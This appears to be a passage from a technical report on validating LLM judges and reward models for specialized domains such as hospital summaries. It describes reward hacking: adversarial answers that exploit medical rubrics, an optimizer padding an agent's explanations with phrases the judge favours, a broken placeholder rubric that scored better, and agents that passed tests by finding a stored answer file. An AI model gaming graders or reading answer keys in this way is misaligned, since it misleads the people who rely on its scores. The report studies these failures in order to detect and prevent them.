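The full method still improved on standard training. According to a gold judge, a small Pythia model's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written references 62.9% of the time with standard training and 73.6% of the time with two rounds of reweighting during training. The gain was smaller for chatbot answers, where a Qwen model's win rate rose from 66.1% to 69.5%.

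Much of the benefit may come from a change to the divergence penalty rather than from the weights. After each update, the team changed the penalty to keep the policy close to its most recent version instead of its starting point. They tested the parts separately, with one training run each.

| Training method | Win rate on summaries |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Standard, with part of the training state reset | 60.0% |
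| Standard, with the new penalty | 67.5% |
| Full method, one reweighting | 68.6% |
| Full method, two reweightings | 71.7% |

The new penalty alone gained 7.9 points, and adding one reweighting raised the gain to 9.0. That 1.1-point difference could be chance because these were single runs, although the second reweighting raised the total gain to 12.1. Weakening the original penalty did not work as well.

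Reweighting deals with response shift, and the study did not measure how the updated reward model performed on other subjects. Reweighting also can't teach the reward model about kinds of output missing from the old comparisons. If the policy starts to write reassuring sentences that no labeled summary included, only new labels can correct the score. Singh and colleagues retrained judges on fresh outputs with new labels, which addresses that gap more directly.

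### Searching for flaws and repairing them

A lab can also look for exploits before the policy finds them. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, did this for rubrics that a language model had written for medical tasks:

1. One model writes a task and a rubric, with points for required content and deductions for errors.
2. A second model, the adversary, sees the rubric and writes an answer that scores as high as possible while being as useless as possible.
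3. The same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric.
4. If the honest answer does not win by at least 0.20 on the rubric's scale, the first model revises the rubric. It may add only requirements that the honest answer alone meets, or errors that the exploit alone contains.
5. After at most two repairs, the policy trains on the task. Exploits also inform the instructions for writing later rubrics.

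Nearly all the original rubrics could be exploited. For example, one task concerned an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat and a history of falls. The rubric gave a high score to an answer that underestimated the patient's stroke risk and recommended a reduced drug dose without the test results to justify it. The repaired rubric added criteria for both errors, and the average reward for the policy's answers fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

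The team trained Qwen models with this method and tested them on HealthBench Professional, which contains 525 tasks written by physicians. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.533, compared with 0.424 for one trained on unrepaired rubrics. Improving the tasks and rubrics during training accounted for most of the difference, raising the score to 0.506 without an adversary, and the adversary added the other 2.7 points. Gains were largest on writing tasks such as discharge summaries and referral letters, where the score rose from 0.199 to 0.590. Consultation and research tasks each gained half a point.

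Training on medical tasks with repaired rubrics also helped in other fields. A 27-billion-parameter model improved by 5.6 points on legal tasks and 7.4 on financial ones in PRBench Hard, a benchmark with rubrics written by experts. Across both fields, its score rose by 6.6 points, from 0.189 to 0.255, compared with 1.2 points after training on unrepaired rubrics.

This is good evidence that the policy did not learn habits from the repaired reward that work only in medicine. But PRBench used its own rubrics, so the result does not show whether the repaired medical rubric would grade well outside medicine, for example on legal advice.

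The repairs reduced the exploit's average lead over the honest answer from 0.43 to 0.01, but the adversary still beat most of the repaired rubrics. During training, it found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases after the first repair.

Dai and colleagues classified 12,147 exploits from medical, legal, financial and scientific training runs. In a third of them, the answer met the requirements but also contained wrong or unsafe statements that no criterion penalized. Another 29% depended on loosely worded criteria, such as those that gave credit for an answer that "mentions" a topic. Missing requirements accounted for 1% or less, yet about four-fifths of the criteria added during repair were requirements. More deductions for false statements might have prevented more of the exploits.

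The method is attractive because it needs no human labels, but this is also a weakness. Judges from OpenAI's GPT family graded both the training and the main tests. Another GPT model, the benchmark's official judge, confirmed the ranking, but these models could share a blind spot that the tests missed. A lab with a physician-written rubric could use the same attack and let physicians decide which repairs to accept, which would take much less of their time than rating hundreds of summaries.

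### Comparing the methods

The gains below come from different tasks and measures, so they do not rank the methods by size.

| Method | Labels needed | Local gain | Effect elsewhere | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain prompt or rubric | A few examples, plus a test set | 8 points in choosing translations | None if used only in its domain | Depends on the model and the rubric |
| Escalation to a stronger judge | About 100 per workload | Matched GPT-6 at lower cost | Accuracy held on two new workloads, with more escalation | Not tested; confident errors escape |
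| Fine-tuning on mixed data | Thousands | 10 points on safety | Lost 4 points on mathematics when other domains joined | Varies widely |
| Merging with a domain model | A few hundred to choose settings | 17 points on mathematics pairs | Lost 1 to 3 points on safety and difficult chat | Not tested |
| Ensemble | Those of its members | Depends on how much their errors differ | Can improve reliability | Often better, but shared errors remain |
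| Distilled specialists | About 74,000 | 14 points over three domains | Gained 2 points on chat; 3 below mixed training on creative-writing pairs | Not tested |
| Rules with a model | None for the rules | 2 points in the policy's mathematics | 4 points in the policy's general science | Strong where rules apply; otherwise depends on the model |
| Reweighting during training | No new ones | 11 points in the policy's win rate on summaries | Not measured | Better according to a gold judge |
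| Finding and repairing flaws | None | 11 points in the policy's medical score | 7 points in the policy's legal and financial score | Better, but new exploits remain |

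## What tests and how many human labels should come before adoption?

Before adopting a specialized evaluator, a lab should test it on groups of data left out of training, on texts edited in ways that have a known effect on quality, and in a small trial of the optimization it plans to run. For the hospital tool, these tests require roughly 700 physician judgments. If the lab only wants to measure average quality, about 300 random labels and a cheap general judge are usually enough, because the labels can correct the judge's errors without fine-tuning.

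### 80% agreement on 15 directories

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. After Wahi tuned its prompt on 15 code directories, the judge's ratings exactly matched the reference labels 80% of the time on those directories and 51.9% of the time on the full suite of 54 repositories.

Those figures correspond to 12 of 15 and 28 of 54. If the 54 include the original 15, as the paper's description suggests, the prompt matched only about 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

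Chance alone could explain part of the gap. Even if nobody had tuned the prompt, matching 12 of 15 labels would give a 95% interval from about 55% to 93%. Trying many prompts makes a lucky result more likely. A prompt with a true agreement rate of 52% has a 2.5% chance of reaching 80% on 15 items. If a lab tries 20 such prompts and their results are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 80% is about 40%.

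The labels also came from different sources. Senior engineers scored the 15 directories and settled their disagreements by consensus. A strong model, tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average, labeled the other 39. The 51.9% therefore mostly measures agreement with another model, as Wahi acknowledges. Fifteen items were too few for both tuning and testing, but nobody knows how far agreement with people fell.

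Small holdouts can mislead even if the lab keeps them separate. On Wahi's largest suite, optimization raised the score by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi treats the similar gains as evidence of generalization, but the held-out gain amounts to only two cases. Most of the other holdouts had four to eight cases, so one case moved the result by 12 to 25 percentage points.

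### Splits by time, generator, site and annotator

A larger random holdout solves the problem of a small sample, but its examples still come from the same months, summarizers, hospitals and physicians as the training data. The lab can use one set of labels for several harder tests. For each test, it leaves out one group, such as a hospital or a summarizer, adapts the judge on the rest, and measures agreement on the group it left out. This takes more computing time but few extra labels.

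| Split | Adapt the judge on | Test it on | Change it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ratings from January to June | Ratings from July to September | Next quarter's summaries |
| Generator | Summaries by two models | Summaries by a third model | A new summarizer |
| Site | Two hospitals | A third hospital | A new customer |
| Annotator | Three physicians' ratings | A fourth physician's ratings | Doctors with other standards |
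| Nearby domain | All discharge summaries | 100 referral letters | A new use of the tool |

The lab should also run the unadapted general judge on every test group, because some groups are harder for any judge. Suppose the adapted judge agrees with physicians on 88% of a random holdout and the general judge on 82%, but at the third hospital the figures are 79% and 80%. The adapted judge's agreement fell nine points and the general judge's fell two, so about seven points of the drop come from the adaptation working less well there.

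With 400 labels in four groups of 100, these tests can detect only large losses. If exactly one of the two judges is right on 20 of 100 summaries, the 95% margin of error for the difference in their accuracy is about 9 percentage points.

The lab also needs to plan which physicians rate which summaries. If each physician rates summaries from only one ward, the lab cannot tell whether differences in the ratings come from the physicians or the wards. Having all the physicians rate some of the same summaries solves this.

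A lab can get more from its labels by choosing which items people rate. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use scores from other language models to make the choice:

1. The judge under test and several other models score every item.
2. The lab calculates the judge's average agreement with the other models on the whole dataset.
3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size it can afford and calculates the same agreement within each.
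4. People label the subset whose figure is closest to the one for the whole dataset.

Across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement, this method reduced the error in estimated agreement by an average of 18.7% compared with random choice. A lab would need 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy, saving up to $1,041.67 on a medical dataset. The benefit was smaller when testing only whether a judge exceeded a deployment threshold, where the method beat random choice in 65% of comparisons.

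The method assumes that the other models disagree with the judge in much the same way people do. If all the models overlook a missing allergy, the lab cannot use their scores to find the summaries that would expose the problem. The chosen items are also not a simple random sample, so the lab should not use methods that assume one when reusing their labels to measure the tool's average quality.

### Edits with a known effect

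A metamorphic test changes a text in a way that should affect its score predictably, then checks whether it does. The test needs no human rating, because only the direction of the change matters. For example, deleting a drug allergy from a summary should lower its accuracy score, while reordering the list of medications should leave it unchanged. Adding a sentence that assures the doctor nothing is missing should not raise the score. A random holdout might contain no such sentence, but the lab can add one to as many summaries as it likes.

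The expected effect of an edit depends on what the judge measures. Adding a relevant detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) therefore uses an AI agent to design separate tests for each judge. The agent reads the judge's instructions, its code and some example inputs, then lists the abilities the judge needs. For each ability, it proposes edits and their expected effects, guided by general requirements such as ignoring irrelevant changes and using the whole scale. It then makes the edits, and another model checks the resulting texts.

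One test for a toxicity judge starts with a neutral passage about a neighborhood energy program. The agent added a sentence comparing a local association to a daycare room and suggesting that it receive documents in very large print, with pictures. The addition contains no profanity, but a good judge should recognize the insult. The test requires

score after the edit ≥ score before the edit − ε

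where ε allows for random variation. A judge that gave every text the same score would pass this test, so a lab also needs tests that require the score to move by a minimum amount.

Ludwick and Hsiao compared SANE with the Judge Reliability Harness, which uses a fixed library of edits, on judges of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. SANE produced 77 validated groups of tests, 31 of which exposed a fault. The fixed library produced 21, of which 10 exposed a fault, but none of those concerned professionalism or toxicity. They also ranked 11 judge models by how often they passed the faithfulness tests. SANE's ranking correlated with a ranking based on human labels at 0.852, compared with 0.100 for the fixed library's ranking.

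The ranking result covers only one criterion, and no person checked the tests. Claude Opus 5 wrote them, and a majority vote of three GPT-5.2 answers decided which were valid. Only about 57% of SANE's planned test cases passed this check, so a lab that skipped it would count many faulty tests as errors by its judge. A physician could check the edits for the hospital tool in far less time than rating whole summaries would take.

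The number of tests determines how small a failure rate the lab can rule out. If a judge passes all n tests of one kind, its true failure rate on such cases is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, if it catches a deleted allergy in all 60 test summaries, that limit is 5%, and if it does so in all 300, the limit is 1%. The limit applies only to allergies deleted in the same way, and the judge could still miss a wrong dose.

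### A trial of optimization

Edits test only for mistakes someone has thought of, while optimization can produce others. If the hospital tool will choose among 16 drafts, the lab can run that selection for 200 patients. For each patient, physicians compare the judge's choice with a random draft from the same 16, without knowing which is which. If physicians would prefer the judge's choice 60% of the time in the long run, 200 comparisons have about an 80% chance of detecting that preference. A judge used for training needs a longer trial, with new human ratings of outputs from several points in a pilot run.

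People should make these comparisons, since a second evaluator can make the same errors as the first. In one of Wahi's projects, an optimizer rewrote the prompt of an agent that reviewed contracts. The new prompt made the agent surround every explanation with standard phrases that the judge favored. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

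The trial can also expose faults in the scoring software. In an early version of Wahi's code-quality system, an optimizer replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the software could not parse, and the software gave every item a default score of 3. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken prompt. Counting unparseable verdicts as failures would have prevented this.

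Wahi also recommends planting a few cases that a system could pass only by cheating. The idea came from a set of 47 contract cases in which one reference answer mistakenly treated an ordinary period as a serious violation. Agents that had found a stored copy of the answers passed all 47 cases, including that one, which made their perfect score suspicious. Without access to the file, the same system passed 68.1%.

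### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

A lab that wants only the share of good summaries does not need a correct verdict on each one. It needs to know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. The earlier formula for the share of summaries on the hospital's dashboard that the judge accepts links these two rates to the judge's pass rate p and the true share of good outputs θ. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves it for θ:

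θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen introduced this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the two error rates.

Suppose the judge passes 70% of summaries, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. The true pass rate is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1), or 71%. If specificity falls to 0.60 in a new department, the same 70% corresponds to a true pass rate of (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1), or 60%. A lab that kept using the old error rates would overstate the true pass rate by 11 points.

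In a study of scientific peer review, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On a labeled sample, the classifier correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. With those error rates, an apparent rate of 5% would mean a true rate of only about 2%, because more than half of the apparent matches would be false. The calculation assumes that error rates measured on only 164 labeled pairs hold for all 65,704.

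The correction can also distort a comparison of two systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the same error rates for both. Suppose 70% of the summaries from an old and a new summarizer are good, but the new one's mistakes are harder to spot. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.80 for the old one and 0.70 for the new one, so it passes 69% and 72% of their summaries. Correcting both with the old error rates gives 70% and 74%. The false difference grows from 3 points to more than 4 because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.70 here. A weaker judge would make this divisor smaller and so widen the false difference further.

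Even if the error rates are stable, the corrected estimate is not very precise. In the hospital example, with 300 labels to estimate the error rates and 2,000 judged summaries, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points. Averaging 300 human labels from the same summaries, without the judge, would give a margin of about 5 points. The correction therefore mainly helps a lab that wants to reuse old labels, but that is also when the error rates are most likely to have changed.

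### Prediction-powered evaluation

Prediction-powered evaluation combines a small set of new human labels with judge scores on many more outputs. For an average score or pass rate, the estimate is

estimate = H + λ × (J_unlabeled − J_labeled)

H is the average human label, J_labeled is the judge's average score on the outputs that people labeled, and J_unlabeled is its average score on the rest. The weight λ controls how much the judge's scores affect the result.

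Suppose physicians accept 70% of 300 randomly chosen summaries. The judge accepts 74% of the same 300 but only 70% of the other 2,000, so the labeled sample was probably a little better than average. With λ = 0.6, the estimated acceptance rate is 0.70 + 0.6 × (0.70 − 0.74), or 67.6%. A judge that is too lenient is equally lenient on average in both groups, so the subtraction cancels the bias.

This works only if the labeled outputs are a random sample of the outputs the lab wants to measure. It fails if physicians label only cardiology summaries, last month's summaries or those the judge scored with low confidence. A lab can label more outputs of one kind, but it then has to weight each label by the inverse of that output's probability of being chosen.

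The best λ depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the human labels. With L labeled and U unlabeled outputs, the variance of the estimate becomes

variance = variance with human labels alone × [1 − ρ² × U / (L + U)]

With many unlabeled outputs, the variance shrinks to about 1 − ρ² times its original size, and the number of labels the lab needs for the same precision shrinks by the same factor. A correlation of ρ = 0.5 reduces the number of labels needed by about 25%, and 0.7 reduces it by about half. If there are only as many unlabeled outputs as labeled ones, the reduction is half as large.

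The table compares the methods for the hospital example, in which the judge passes 70% of 2,000 unlabeled summaries. The margins assume a specificity of 0.80, which implies a true pass rate of 71%. The last column gives the error if specificity has fallen to 0.60 without the lab noticing, in which case the same 70% corresponds to a true pass rate of 60%.

| Method | Human labels | 95% margin | Error after the fall |
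|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | None | 2 points | 10 points too high |
| Correction with old error rates | 300 old | 6 points | 11 points too high |
| Average of human labels | 300 new | 5 points | No bias |
| Prediction-powered evaluation | 300 new | 4 points | No bias |

The judge's own pass rate has the smallest margin and one of the largest errors, because scoring more summaries cannot remove its bias.

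### Metrics ranked by the labels they save

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied the method to comparisons of two translation systems. This is a different team from the one that measured overoptimization in 2022. When people and a metric score both systems on the same segments, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their scores:

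share of labels saved ≈ correlation(human difference, metric difference)²

The team averaged this figure over all pairs of systems in six WMT datasets.

| Labels saved (%) | Best metric | COMET | GEMBA | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | 15.5 | 14.0 | – | 1.3 |
| English to Russian, 2022 | 13.5 | 10.2 | – | 1.4 |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | 9.3 | 9.3 | – | 0.5 |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | 18.6 | 14.9 | 9.0 | 0.3 |
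| Japanese to English, 2023 | 10.1 | 9.6 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | 12.4 | 11.2 | 6.9 | 4.3 |

Even the best metric reduces the number of human labels needed by only 9% to 19%, because it is hard to predict which of two good translations people will prefer and by how much. Estimating one system's average score is easier. On English to German, the best metric's correlation with human scores within a single system averaged 0.54, which would reduce the number of labels needed by about 29%.

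COMET saved more human labels than the prompted judge GEMBA on all three datasets that included both. A fine-tuned metric can therefore still be useful for measurement, although these versions of GEMBA are from 2023 and 2024 and a current judge might do better. Metrics that ranked systems well did not always save many labels. On Japanese-to-English translation, GEMBA was third of 35 metrics by soft pairwise accuracy but 16th by labels saved.

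The design of the human evaluation often affects the number of labels needed more than the metric does. With human scores alone, having people rate the two systems on different segments instead of the same ones would have raised the variance by 16% to 181%. For English to German the increase was 128%, so rating the same segments saved more than half the labels, far more than the best metric did.

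Gao and colleagues also tested the method by repeatedly drawing 20 to 200 labeled segments and 800 unlabeled ones. Confidence intervals based only on GEMBA's scores contained the true difference about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. The prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone.

With very few labels, the usual significance test is unreliable. In simulations with 20 labels, it gave false positives in 7% to 12% of cases, above its stated rate of 5%. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the score differences at random to measure how large a gap chance produces, stayed close to 5%.

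The number of labels a comparison needs depends mostly on the size of the difference it must detect. Suppose the hospital compares two summarizers on a 5-point scale, and the difference between their ratings for the same patient has a standard deviation of 1. Detecting an average improvement of 0.2 points with 80% probability takes about 196 patients, or 392 ratings. At ten minutes each, that is about 65 hours of physicians' time. A judge whose score differences correlate with the physicians' at 0.35 would save about 8 of those hours, and one with a correlation of 0.7 would save about 32.

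### Checks on a calibration the lab wants to reuse

Prediction-powered evaluation needs new labels for every measurement. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, instead reuse a calibration and check whether it still holds:

1. They collect labels for some outputs of one system and fit a curve that converts each judge score into an expected label. The expected label never falls as the score rises, and the fit can also take the length of the response into account.
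2. They apply the curve to the judge's scores for another system and average the results.
3. They label 50 to 200 of the new system's outputs and test whether the average difference between the actual and expected labels is zero.
4. If the test fails, they recalibrate or decline to report an absolute score for that system.

A test of this calibration used five systems and 4,961 questions from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 nano as the cheap judge and GPT-5 providing the labels. Calibration reduced the typical error in a system's average score from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ranking improved less, with the share of pairs in the right order rising from 90.9% to 94.4%. The calibration remained accurate for three new systems, but the calibrated score for a system instructed to be unhelpful was 0.31 too high.

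The method also checks for scores outside the calibrated range. If the labeled outputs all scored between 4 and 8, the curve gives a 9 the same expected label as an 8. When more than 5% of a system's scores fall outside the range, Landesberg and Narayan withhold its absolute score until they have labels for outputs with such scores, though they may still report a ranking. This check is especially useful after optimization, which pushes scores toward the top of the scale.

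An optimized system can also produce bad outputs with ordinary scores, so the lab still needs the labels in step 3. In the hospital example, if specificity fell from 0.80 to 0.60 while the judge still passed 70% of summaries, the test would detect the problem about half the time with 50 labels and 97% of the time with 200. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, so the researchers suggest checking score bands separately if that matters.

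They compared their calibration with the correction for sensitivity and specificity on 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers. The calibration's confidence intervals were about nine times narrower, partly because it uses the judge's full score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. But the correction did better when the calibration and test sets had different mixes of labels. When 30% of calibration labels were positive, compared with 51% of test labels, the calibration's estimates were 14 points too low, while the correction's average bias stayed below one point. A lab that deliberately collects many bad examples should therefore not fit an unweighted calibration curve to them.

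The main results are less informative about human judgment because the labels came from GPT-5. Physicians probably disagree with one another more than repeated answers from one model would, and GPT-5 may share errors with the cheaper model from the same company. The checks would work the same way with physicians' labels, but a lab should expect wider margins.

### Measuring without fine-tuning

When the aim is only to measure average quality or compare two versions, a cheap general judge and human labels on a few hundred randomly chosen outputs can usually replace a fine-tuned judge. The labels are used to correct the judge's bias, so if the judge is less accurate, more labels are needed for the same precision, but the result is not distorted.

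Suppose the general judge's correlation with physicians is 0.5, and fine-tuning would raise it to 0.7. A measurement that takes 300 labels with the general judge would take about 204 with the specialized one, a saving of 96. If fine-tuning required 1,000 labels, the size of the first batch that improved COMET on biomedical text, it would take eleven measurements to save more labels than fine-tuning used. By then the summarizer may have changed, and the specialized judge may need retraining.

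The lab must keep these labels separate from any it uses to improve the judge's prompt. Otherwise the prompt may fit the labeled summaries better than the rest, in which case the judge's bias would no longer cancel out.

This approach corrects averages but not individual verdicts, so it does not help the hospital tool choose the best of 16 drafts or provide a safe reward for training. It also gives only rough estimates for small groups. If the 300 labels are split equally among ten departments, each department has 30, and its pass rate has a margin of error of about 14 points. An error that occurs in 1% of summaries would appear about three times in the sample, too few to tell whether a new version has made it twice as common.
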